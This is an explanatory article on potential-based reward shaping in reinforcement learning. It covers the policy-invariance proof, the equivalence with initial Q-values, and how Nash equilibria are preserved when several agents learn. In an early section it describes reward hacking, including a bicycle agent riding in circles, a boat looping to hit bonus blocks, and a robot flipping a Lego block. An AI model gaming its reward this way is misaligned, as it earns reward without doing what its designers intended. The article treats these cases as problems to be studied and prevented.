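# Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Human Common Sense in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

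## What are reward shaping and multi-agent reinforcement learning, and what does "common sense" mean here?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Potential-based reward shaping gives the program extra rewards on the way to a goal, and provably does not change which way of doing the task is best. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn in the same environment, such as robots in a warehouse or players in a simulated football match. Researchers have combined the two, hoping that groups of agents will behave in ways people find sensible, such as staying out of each other's path, giving way, and keeping a formation.

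### Learning from reward

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) illustrates the basic terms with a Mars rover that has collected samples and must return to its base. The rover's *state* is its situation at any moment: at the start, at Site A, at Site B, at the base, stuck, or destroyed. It has two *actions*, left and right. Going right from the start takes it down a steep slope straight to the base, but it falls off a cliff with probability 0.5. Going left takes it on a longer route past both sites, with a probability of about 0.3 that it gets stuck on rocky ground.

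After each action the rover receives a *reward*, a single number: +10 for reaching the base, −10 for destruction, −3 for getting stuck, and −1 for each day's travel to a site. These numbers make up the *base reward*, the task's reward before anyone adds to it. An *episode* is one run of the task that ends when the rover reaches a *terminal state*, here the base, the rocks or the bottom of the cliff.

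A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. With γ = 0.9, a rover that takes the long way and arrives safely has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. The expected return, which averages over the risk of getting stuck, is about 3.5 for the long way and 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 for the slope. A *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. An *optimal policy* has the highest value attainable in every state, so here it takes the long way. With γ = 0.5, the distant +10 counts for so much less that the long way's expected return falls slightly below 0, and the optimal policy takes the risky slope instead.

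The rover at least gets some informative number after every move. Many tasks offer far less. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, used a grid of 20 by 20 squares in which the learner starts in one corner and earns nothing at all until it reaches the opposite one. Researchers call such a reward *sparse*. The reason it slows learning is visible in the update rule of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each one the return to expect after taking action a in state s. When action a leads from s to a new state s′ and brings reward r, the algorithm makes the adjustment

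Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α sets the size of the step and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. If the table starts at zero and r is zero, everything in the bracket is zero and the table stays as it was. The learner wanders at random until it happens on the far corner, nearly forty moves away by the shortest path. Even then, its first success alters only the entry for the final move. Later episodes have to carry the information back towards the start, square by square.

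Designers who know roughly where the goal lies can speed up learning by rewarding progress toward it. Harutyunyan and colleagues trace the word *shaping* to experimental psychology and B. F. Skinner, who found that to train a rat to push a lever, he had to reward any movement toward the lever, since the rat might take a very long time to push it unprompted. In reinforcement learning, *reward shaping* means adding an extra reward F to the base reward r, so that the agent learns from r + F.

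### The bicycle that rode in circles

The extra reward can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In the standard example, from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but "did not punish it for ...". The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because on each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away.

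Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the trap with a numerical example. Each step gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting, so the rider should go straight to the goal. Suppose the rider also gets a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gives +2 and a step back still gives -1, so a rider who keeps going forward and back gains 1 on every round trip for as long as the episode lasts. The goal gives its reward only once and ends the episode. The circling rider therefore has the higher return under the new rewards, and an algorithm that learns to circle is working correctly.

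Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the effect in their grid by rewarding the learner for every move right or down, the two directions that lead to the goal. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, this learner got worse with training because it found a loop of rewarded moves and stopped heading for the goal in the far corner. A similar bonus did much less harm when the team tried it on balancing a pole on a moving cart. The aim in that task is to keep the episode going as long as possible, so a learner that loops forever is partly doing what the task requires. How much harm a careless bonus does depends on whether it rewards something the task also needs.

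The bicycle example is a case of *reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, in which an agent earns a high reward without achieving what the designer intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples when they wrote *Specification gaming* (2020). In one, designers gave an agent steering a boat in the racing game Coast Runners a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it circled round hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. In another, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the red block over. The boat's task made sense until the bonus was added, but the robot arm's reward for the task itself was wrong, so designing bonuses more carefully would not have fixed it.

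Potential-based shaping is a remedy for the boat's kind of failure. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs in reward shaping to extra rewards that lack a particular form. In that form, the designer writes a *potential function* Φ, which gives each state a number for how promising it is, and the learner gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this form leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were, a property they called *policy invariance*. (The potential function of shaping scores states and is unrelated to that of a "potential game" in game theory, where one function of everybody's actions tracks what each player gains by changing its own.)

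### Several learners at once

The rover and bicycle examples each involved a single agent. The standard model for several agents is the *stochastic game*, in which the agents share one set of states. At each step, all the agents choose their actions simultaneously, and the combination of these actions, called the *joint action*, determines the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives its own reward. The agents' rewards may be identical, as in a team, opposed, as in chess, or more loosely related, as they are for drivers who all want to get home early and avoid a crash.

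With several agents, an agent usually has no single best policy, because how well a policy does depends on what the other agents do. The usual substitute is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Formally, Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′, where Uᵢ is agent i's expected return, πᵢ is its policy and π₋ᵢ denotes the other agents' policies.

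Suppose two robots meet at a doorway wide enough for one. If both go, they collide and lose 5 each. If both wait, they get nothing. If one goes and the other waits, the one that goes earns 2 and the one that waits earns 1. "Robot A goes, robot B waits" is a Nash equilibrium because A would drop from 2 to 0 by waiting, and B would drop from 1 to −5 by going. "B goes, A waits" is an equilibrium for the same reasons. Both fit the definition equally well. *Equilibrium selection* is the problem of which equilibrium a group of learners ends up in when there are several.

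The doorway also shows why learning alongside other agents is harder than learning alone. Suppose that early in training B goes half the time. Going then earns A (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5 on average and waiting earns 0.5, so A learns to wait. B, in the same position, learns to wait too. Once B always waits, going earns A 2 and waiting earns nothing, so A's learned preference for waiting is out of date. If both now switch to going, they collide. The rules of the doorway stay the same throughout. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) explain that when an agent treats the others as part of its environment, the same action in the same state has different consequences as training goes on, because the others are learning too. They add that such learners are not guaranteed to reach the best equilibrium even when they do settle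 on one.

Adding agents makes this worse. Eleven players with five actions each have nearly 49 million joint actions in every state. Sparse rewards also become harder to interpret. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a foraging task in which robots must combine their strength to lift an item. When the item is collected, the whole team receives +1, including a robot that was too weak to help, and that robot cannot tell from the reward that its effort was wasted. The case for guiding learners is therefore stronger with many agents than with one, and it is more tempting to base that guidance on what people already know about getting along.

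### What "common sense" covers

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use "human common sense" for what simulated football teams lacked. They trained eleven-a-side teams with two established algorithms and found that players without the ball failed to spread into a reasonable formation or made no useful runs to receive a pass. They use *policy alignment* to mean that learned policies should pursue performance and also agree with human common sense and ways of thinking. They later give a potential function plain instructions such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". In work on robots and vehicles, common sense more often means avoiding collisions and letting others go first. This literature has no agreed formal definition, but a workable one is what most people would expect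 a competent and considerate participant to do without being told.

That definition combines two things that can occur separately, and the examples add a third. Some of what people call common sense is **competence**. A robot that drives into another robot lowers its own return, and a football team that leaves its ball carrier without a pass will presumably score less. Agents that trained long enough and explored well enough would learn to avoid these mistakes from the base reward, so agents that still make them have not learned well enough.

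Some of it is **convention**. Albrecht and colleagues describe a two-player game in which both players receive 10 if they both choose A, 10 if they both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Choosing which side of the road to drive on has the same structure. Either side works if everyone uses it, so the base reward gives an agent no reason to prefer the one people use. A skilled agent can therefore learn the wrong convention, and will find out only when it meets someone who learned the other.

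The rest is **consideration** for others, where the sensible act leaves the agent worse off. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Albrecht and colleagues' version, two players lose 1 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses 5. Each player loses less by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. A perfectly trained selfish agent therefore defects, and more training will not make it considerate because cooperating would lower its reward.

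The same act can fall under any of these headings. A robot that waits at a doorway to avoid a crash is competent. If either robot could go first and it waits because robots coming from the left always wait, it is following a convention. If it could safely go first but lets a robot with a heavier load pass, even though waiting sets it back and it gets nothing in return, it is being considerate. The three robots might look identical on video. The word *norm*, meaning a shared expectation about how to behave towards others, covers both convention and consideration, so it is unhelpful when somebody has to write a reward.

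Football is ambiguous in the same way. If teams that keep a formation win more matches, the teams without one had not learned to play well. If teams without one win just as often, asking for a formation is asking for a human style of play that doesn't win more matches. Ma and colleagues lean towards a third explanation, that the algorithms exploit loopholes in the simulator and find tactics that would be of little use on a real pitch. The fault would then lie in the task, as it did with the Lego blocks.

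These distinctions matter because potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy before shaping is still the best policy after it. The bicycle can no longer gain reward by riding in circles. Yet researchers also propose this kind of shaping as a way to change how agents behave. Ma and colleagues claim that their method both preserves the optimal policy and brings the policy into line with human common sense. These claims are compatible if the optimal policy was already sensible, but if it wasn't, the guarantee means that the behaviour the designer wanted to remove is still optimal.

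## Why does a potential-based reward leave the optimal policy unchanged?

A potential-based reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged because the agent gains potential when it enters a state and loses the same amount when it leaves. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards therefore add up to an amount that depends on where the agent started, not on what it did.

### The theorem and a small example

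Ng and colleagues proved their result for a *Markov decision process*, which is a stochastic game with only one agent. The designer chooses a potential function Φ and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the base reward R for every move from s to s′. The theorem is that a policy is optimal for R + F exactly when it is optimal for R. The potential doesn't have to be accurate, or even sensible: as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes, the ordering of policies stays the same whether or not Φ is correct. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits a similar result to Porteus in 1975, who called it the transformation method.

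A small task with a bad potential illustrates the theorem. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. From the start state s₀, the agent can take route A through state a or route B through state b. The first step earns nothing on either route. The second step ends the episode and earns 10 on route A and 12 on route B. The discounted returns are 0.9 × 10 = 9 for A and 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 for B, so B is better by 1.8.

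Suppose the designer wrongly thinks that state a is promising and state b is hopeless, and sets Φ(s₀) = 2, Φ(a) = 8 and Φ(b) = 0, with Φ = 0 at the end of both routes.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Base return | 9 | 10.8 |
| Shaped reward, step 1 | 0.9 × 8 − 2 = 5.2 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Shaped reward, step 2 | 10 + 0 − 8 = 2 | 12 + 0 − 0 = 12 |
| Shaped return | 5.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 7.0 | −2 + 0.9 × 12 = 8.8 |

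After one step, an agent on route A is 7.2 ahead. On the second step it leaves state a and loses that state's potential of 8, which is worth 7.2 after discounting, the same amount it gained by arriving there. On both routes, the shaped return is lower than the base return by 2, the potential of the start, so B's return is still 1.8 higher than A's.

### The proof

The same thing happens on any path. Let the agent pass through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. Its discounted shaping rewards are

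[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears with a plus sign in the first bracket and with a minus sign once γ multiplies out the second. γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so does every later term except the last. Mathematicians call such a sum *telescoping*. What remains is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the term containing s_T vanishes, the shaped return is the base return minus Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. This also holds in a random environment, because the identity is true on each path and therefore for any average over paths. The designer can therefore use potential-based shaping without knowing the environment's dynamics.

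This argument compares whole policies from a given start, but an optimal policy has to be best in every state. Klassen's slides set out a proof that goes state by state. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and acts optimally from then on. These values satisfy the *Bellman equation*, which splits a return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

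where E is the average over possible next states s′ and the maximum runs over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then add γΦ(s′) inside the bracket and take it away again, this time inside the maximum, where it makes no difference to which action is best because it is the same for all of them. The result is

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The first three terms in the bracket are the shaped reward, so Q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. That equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ gives the optimal values of the shaped task. Shaping therefore subtracts the same number, Φ(s), from the value of every action in state s, which leaves the highest-valued action unchanged.

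The identity holds for every policy, not only the optimal one, so a policy that falls 1.8 short of the best return in the original task also falls 1.8 short in the shaped task, as route A did. This matters because learning algorithms usually stop at a policy that is nearly optimal. Without the identity, a policy close to the best return in the shaped task could be far from the best return in the original task.

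### Why circling no longer pays

Klassen applies potential-based shaping to the bicycle that gained reward by going back and forth. The successive positions on the way to the goal get potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward gives −1 + 3 = 2, as it did with the careless bonus, but a step back now gives −1 − 3 = −4. A round trip therefore gives −2, the same as two steps in the original task.

The careless bonus went wrong because it included a fixed reward for every step, whatever the direction. A reward of 3 for a step forward and 0 for a step back is the same as 1.5 for every step, plus another 1.5 if the step is forward or minus 1.5 if it is back. A potential that rises by 1.5 per position would produce the part that depends on direction, which cancels over a round trip. The fixed 1.5 doesn't cancel, and since the penalty for a step is only 1, it leaves the rider with a net gain of 0.5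 for every move that keeps the episode going. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by a language model, singles out such repeated per-step bonuses as a direct hazard in tasks that end, because they can favour longer episodes.

With discounting, a loop can earn shaping reward, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the common claim that it never does. Suppose a state has a potential of −10 and γ = 0.9. An agent that stays there receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 on every step, which seems to reward idling. If it stays forever, its discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it leaves at once for a terminal state with a potential of 0, it receives 0 + 10 = 10. If it waits one step and then leaves, it receives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The shaping total is the same whatever the agent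 does, so only the base reward can make one course of action better than another.

### What the proof needs

The cancellation depends on conditions that a designer can easily break by accident. One is that the shaping reward must use the learner's discount factor. Suppose the learner discounts by 0.9, but the designer leaves γ out and gives a shaping reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s). An agent that moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10 receives 10. When it moves back on the next step, it loses 10, which discounting reduces to 9. Each round trip yields a net gain of 1, so the agent is rewarded for going in circles, as the bicycle was. With the correct formula, the first move would earn 9 and the round trip would yield zero. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* gives the missing discount as one reason its generated rewards, which also reward progress, are not guaranteed to leave the optimal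 policy unchanged.

The potential must also be bounded, meaning that its values stay between fixed limits. If the potential doubles at every step along an endless road (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and γ is 0.9, each step forward earns 0.8 times the current potential. The agent could then collect ever larger shaping rewards by travelling forever, and the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) would grow instead of shrinking to zero. This can't happen in a task with finitely many states. Without discounting, the leftover term doesn't shrink over time even when the potential is bounded, and the proof in Klassen's slides then assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state with no further rewards.

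The condition on terminal states causes the most trouble in practice. When an episode stops after T steps, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains in the shaped return, and the agent's choices affect it by influencing where and when the episode stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which this term reverses the optimal policy. From a state with potential 0, one exit earns nothing and leads to a terminal state with potential 1,000, while the other earns 100 and leads to a terminal state with potential 10. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent learns to take the exit that earns nothing. Grześ's solution is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero, which restores the original rewards of 0 and 100.

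The final step needs a shaping reward because that is when the agent gives back the potential it has accumulated. Grześ had once proposed the seemingly simpler option of leaving the potential alone and giving no shaping reward on that step, but he shows that this fails because the misleading difference can occur in the states just before the end. Without shaping on the second step, an agent on route A keeps the 5.2 from the first step and earns the full 10 afterwards, for a return of 14.2, against 8.8 on route B.

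The potential must be zero in whichever state an episode ends, even if a time limit cuts the episode off there. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Bahrpeyma warns that learning a potential from data doesn't ensure that it is zero at terminal states, so the designer has to set it to zero there. Klassen's bicycle example can use a potential of 9 at the goal without changing the optimal policy only because it has a single goal and no discounting, so every completed ride gains the same 9. The requirement also limits how a designer can use a low potential for a crash, since a crash usually ends the episode.

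### Is it the only safe form?

People often overstate the second half of the theorem. Ng and colleagues write that any other transformation, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* state this formally. If an added reward F does not have the potential-based form, then there exist some probabilities of moving between states and some base reward for which no policy that is optimal after shaping was optimal before. Such a bonus may still leave the optimal policy unchanged in other tasks.

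A bonus of 1 for entering a, with no penalty for leaving it, is not potential-based. In the two-route task it does no harm, because it raises route A's return from 9 to 10, which is still below route B's 10.8. If the last step of route B earned 10.5 instead of 12, B's return would be 9.45. B would then be the better route without the bonus, but A would be better with it. A designer who uses this bonus is relying on the gap between the routes' returns being larger than the bonus, and a designer who knows the gap has little need of shaping.

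The example also shows roughly why the second half is true. If a shaping reward can't be written as a difference of potentials, some state has two courses from it that collect different totals of the shaping reward. If the base reward is higher for the course that collects less, but by a margin smaller than that difference, the shaped agent prefers the wrong course. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes the argument exact by borrowing from physics, where a force is conservative if the energy needed to move between two points doesn't depend on the path. The paper calls a reward function conservative if all infinite paths from the same state collect the same discounted total of it, and proves that the conservative reward functions are precisely those that come from a bounded potential.

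Jenner and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how much the second half of Ng and colleagues' result, that only potential-based shaping is safe, depends on the designer's ignorance. Ng and colleagues assumed a designer who knows nothing about the environment, so that any state might follow any other. Real designers know more. In a grid world, for instance, they may not know where the walls are but can be certain that the agent won't jump from one corner to the opposite one. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping is still the only safe kind of added reward under this sort of partial knowledge, provided that wherever two different next states are possible, different actions could lead to them, so that the agent might be able to choose.

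If the task is fully known, reward changes that are not potential-based can also preserve its optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that do this for a given task, including some that could alter the optimal policies of other tasks.

The guarantee can also hold for bonuses that depend on more than two successive states. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) studies bonuses for exploring, which depend on what the agent has seen before. One of its methods adds the bonus to the reward when the agent earns it, then subtracts it, suitably discounted, by the end of the episode. This applies Ng and colleagues' cancellation to the agent's history instead of its current state. In two small test environments,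 a locked-door maze and a walk along a cliff, the corrected bonuses kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy. Other work has extended the theorem to potentials that change during learning and to the Nash equilibria of several agents.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

The telescoping sum explains why shaping can't change the optimal policy. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains how shaping affects learning. It compares two Q-learners that keep their estimates in a table. One starts with zeros and receives shaping rewards in addition to the base reward. The other receives only the base reward, but starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s. Wiewiora proved that if both go through the same experiences, they make identical changes to their tables at every update.

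The proof is by induction. Suppose that at some moment the unshaped learner's table equals the shaped learner's table Q plus Φ, as it does at the start. Both now take action a in s, receive r and arrive in s′. Q-learning moves an entry by α times an error term, and for the shaped learner that term is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

For the unshaped learner it is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

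Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, so it can be taken outside the maximum, which makes the two expressions equal. Both entries therefore change by the same amount, and the tables still differ by exactly Φ. The same reasoning applies to every later experience.

In the two-route task, a learner whose table starts at Φ has 2 in both entries for s₀ and 8 in the entry for a. When it first tries route A, it compares 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 with its estimate of 2. The error is 5.2, which equals the shaped reward in the table above. On route B, it compares 0 with 2, and the error is −2. Shaping with a potential therefore amounts to giving the learner an initial value estimate for each state, which experience then corrects. The terminal condition also fits this account, because a learner takes no action in a terminal state and the value there is fixed at zero.

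Identical updates lead to identical behaviour only if the learner chooses actions by the *differences* between their values, as most common rules do. The greedy rule takes the action with the highest value, the ε-greedy rule does the same but occasionally picks at random, and the softmax rule gives higher-valued actions exponentially greater probability. Adding Φ(s) to the value of every action in a state does not change how any of these rules choose. A rule that picked actions in proportion to their values would, with values of 1 and 3, choose the better action 75% of the time, but only about 54% of the time after 10 was added to both.

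The equivalence also assumes that the learner stores its value estimates in a table. A neural network has no separate entry for each state that a designer could fill in beforehand, and updating the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the equivalence for neural networks. Wiewiora concluded that with a table, it is simpler to set the starting values than to add shaping rewards. He thought shaping might still be useful when states vary continuously, because the designer can use any function of the state as the potential, including one that the learner's representation could not express.

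### What makes a potential good

Since shaping is a choice of starting values, it can slow learning as well as speed it up. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where an agent must find a goal. If the starting values are too low, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because each place the agent tries turns out worse than its starting value, so the agent moves on to places it hasn't tried. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) also cautions that a bad potential can delay learning by an arbitrary amount, since it may steer exploration away from the useful parts of the environment even though the optimal policy stays the same.

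The misleading potential in the two-route task does this on a small scale. If the shaped learner starts with estimates of zero, replaces each old estimate completely with the new one (α = 1), and tries each route once, its estimates are 5.2 for A and −2 for B. Without shaping, both would be 0. A second trip along B would raise its estimate to 8.8, because the learner has now discovered the 12 at b, but a greedy learner keeps taking route A, whose estimate settles at 7.0. The optimal policy is unchanged, but the learner never finds it. Occasional random exploration would fix this in a task with only two routes, but in a large task it could take a long time.

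The best potential is V*, the value function of an optimal policy. In the two-route task, V* is 10.8 at the start, 10 at a and 12 at b. The first step along route A then has a shaped reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10.8 = −1.8, and the first step along route B has a shaped reward of 0.9 × 12 − 10.8 = 0. The second step has a shaped reward of 0 on either route, so the agent receives the full penalty of 1.8 for choosing A as soon as it makes the choice.

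The general formula gives the same result for any task. Shaped values are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), so with Φ = V* they become Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for optimal actions and negative for all others. The same is true of the immediate shaped reward on average, so the agent can pick the action with the highest average immediate reward without looking ahead. This removes the delay between an action and its consequences that makes sparse rewards hard to learn from.

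Designers don't know V* before training, because knowing it would mean having already solved the task, but they can use a rough estimate instead. Ng and colleagues tried this in a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. They compared this potential, and another half its size, with learning without shaping. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. For this version, they based the potential on how many of the five targets the agent had reached and assumed it was halfway to the next one. Forbes and colleagues report that the shaped agent learned to reach the series of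 targets faster in this grid.

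## What does the guarantee say when several agents learn at once?

When several agents learn at once, potential-based shaping does not change the game's Nash equilibria. But many games have several equilibria, and the extra reward can affect which one the agents learn.

### From best policy to best response

When two robots meet at a doorway, neither has a single best policy, because whether one should go depends on whether the other waits. But if the other robot's policy is fixed, its behaviour is part of the environment, and the first robot faces an ordinary Markov decision process, to which the single-agent theorem applies. Game theorists call a policy with the highest return in that process a *best response* to the other robot's policy. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the other agents' policies.

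Shaping therefore preserves the equilibria if it preserves every best response. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping does. Researchers were already using it with several agents by then, without having checked that the single-agent proofs still held.

Suppose that every agent except agent i keeps to a fixed policy. The joint actions of all the agents determine the path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, but agent i's shaping rewards depend only on the states along that path. They telescope as they did for a single agent. If the potential is bounded and is zero wherever an episode ends, agent i's shaped return is

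Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φᵢ(s₀),

where Uᵢ is its base return, πᵢ its own policy and π₋ᵢ the policies of the others. If agent i switches to another policy πᵢ′, its shaped return is Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φᵢ(s₀). The potential of the start drops out of the difference, so agent i gains or loses exactly as much by switching as it did without shaping. If no agent could gain by switching before, none can now, and the reverse also holds. Shaping therefore neither removes an equilibrium nor creates one.

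Shaping one agent's reward does not change the others' rewards, so the argument applies to each agent separately and holds whether the designer shapes one agent, some of them or all. It also covers near-equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than some small amount by switching strategies.

In the doorway game, suppose robot A's potential is 3 at the doorway and 0 afterwards, when the episode is over. A's shaping reward is then −3 whatever the two robots do. If B waits, A now gets −1 instead of 2 for going, and −3 instead of 0 for waiting. A still loses 2 by switching from going to waiting, and B's payoffs haven't changed, so "A goes, B waits" is still an equilibrium.

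*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) reaches the same result by extending the state-by-state proof for a single agent. Shaping now lowers agent i's value for every joint action in state s by Φᵢ(s), assuming equilibrium play afterwards. The proof explicitly gives each agent its own potential, which designers need for norms that assign different roles, such as one robot going through a door while the other waits.

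### What the converse covers

Lu and colleagues also proved a converse. If the added rewards are not potential-based, "there may exist" transition probabilities and base rewards for which an equilibrium of the shaped game is not an equilibrium of the original. As with a single agent, such rewards may still be harmless in the designer's particular game.

Lu and colleagues construct an example with three states. Player 1 can move from the first state to the third directly or by a detour through the second. Δ is the amount by which the discounted added rewards on the detour exceed those on the direct route. If the added rewards came from a potential, Δ would be zero. They set the base reward at Δ/2 for the direct route and zero for the detour. If Δ is 2, the direct route is better by 1 before shaping and worse by 1 afterwards, so player 1's equilibrium policy changes from the direct route to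 the detour.

The other players' actions have no effect on where player 1 goes in this game. The construction is essentially the single-agent counterexample with extra players added, so it gives no evidence that interaction between agents makes other kinds of bonus more dangerous.

Other reward changes can also preserve the equilibria, under extra assumptions. Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, replace the base reward with a learned one. They prove that in a deterministic environment, an agent has the same best responses under any two reward functions that rank all of its possible trajectories in the same order. Such a reward has to preserve only the order of returns, whereas potential-based shaping also preserves the differences between them.

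When outcomes are random, keeping them in the same order isn't enough to preserve the best choice. Suppose an agent can take a sure 5 or toss a coin for 0 or 9, which is worth 4.5 on average. Raising the 9 to 20 keeps the three outcomes in the same order, but the toss is now worth 10 on average, so the agent should choose the toss. Another agent that chooses at random has the same effect as the coin, even in a deterministic environment. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it changes every return by the same constant, so the average returns also change by that constant and stay in the same order.

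### Comparisons between equilibria

The amount Φᵢ(s₀) does not depend on the other agents' policies either. Shaping therefore does not change how any two joint policies compare for agent i, even if every agent's policy differs between the two.

Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that shaping preserves every property that depends only on the order of expected returns or the differences between them. One such property is Pareto optimality, which an outcome has if no alternative makes one agent better off without making another worse off. If one equilibrium is better than another for every agent before shaping, it remains so afterwards, by the same margins. Shaping also preserves the ranking of outcomes by the agents' total return.

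A designer therefore cannot use a potential to eliminate an undesirable equilibrium or to make it less rewarding compared with a better one.

The guarantee does not cover comparisons between different agents' returns, because shaping may shift each agent's return by a different amount. At the doorway, A earned 2 and B earned 1 when A went first. With A's potential of 3, A earns −1 and B still earns 1, so A now appears worse off than B. Judging whether an outcome is fair therefore requires the base rewards.

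### How shaping selects an equilibrium

A potential affects how soon a single tabular Q-learner reaches an optimal policy, but not whether it does, provided it explores enough. This guarantee does not hold when several agents learn at once. Devlin and Kudenko showed that a fixed potential is equivalent to a set of starting values for several Q-learners too, and cited earlier work by Wellman and Hu in which the outcome of group learning was highly sensitive to the agents' initial beliefs. Shaping even one agent changes its early choices, which affect what all the others experience.

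To demonstrate this, Devlin and Kudenko adapted a coordination game by Craig Boutilier with two agents and six states. In s₁, the first agent alone decides where to go. One action leads through s₃ to s₆, a safe outcome worth +9. The other leads to s₂, where each agent chooses a or b. If their choices match, they reach s₄ and receive +10. If not, they reach s₅ and receive −10.

Matching on a and matching on b are both equilibria. If the agents' choices would match with probability p, the first agent expects 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 from entering s₂, which exceeds the 9 from the safe route only if p is above 0.95. Taking the safe route is therefore also an equilibrium if the second agent's choice in s₂ would be hard enough to predict. No equilibrium leads to −10, since the first agent could always take the safe route.

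Devlin and Kudenko compared four pairs of Q-learners. The first pair received no shaping. The second had a good potential of 5 at s₁, 10 at s₂, 15 at s₄ and 0 elsewhere. The third had a bad potential, with the 15 at s₅, the mismatch, instead of s₄. The fourth received plain bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 on entering s₁, s₂ and s₅, with no later deduction. Devlin and Kudenko ran the experiment 100 times, training each pair for 100,000 episodes without discounting.

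The table gives the total return of each outcome, assuming that the potential is zero once the episode is over.

| Added reward | Match (s₄) | Mismatch (s₅) | Safe route (s₆) | Where the agents settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −10 | 9 | Match in 72% of runs |
| Good potential | 5 | −15 | 4 | Match in 100% of runs |
| Bad potential | 5 | −15 | 4 | Match in 0% of runs; safe route instead |
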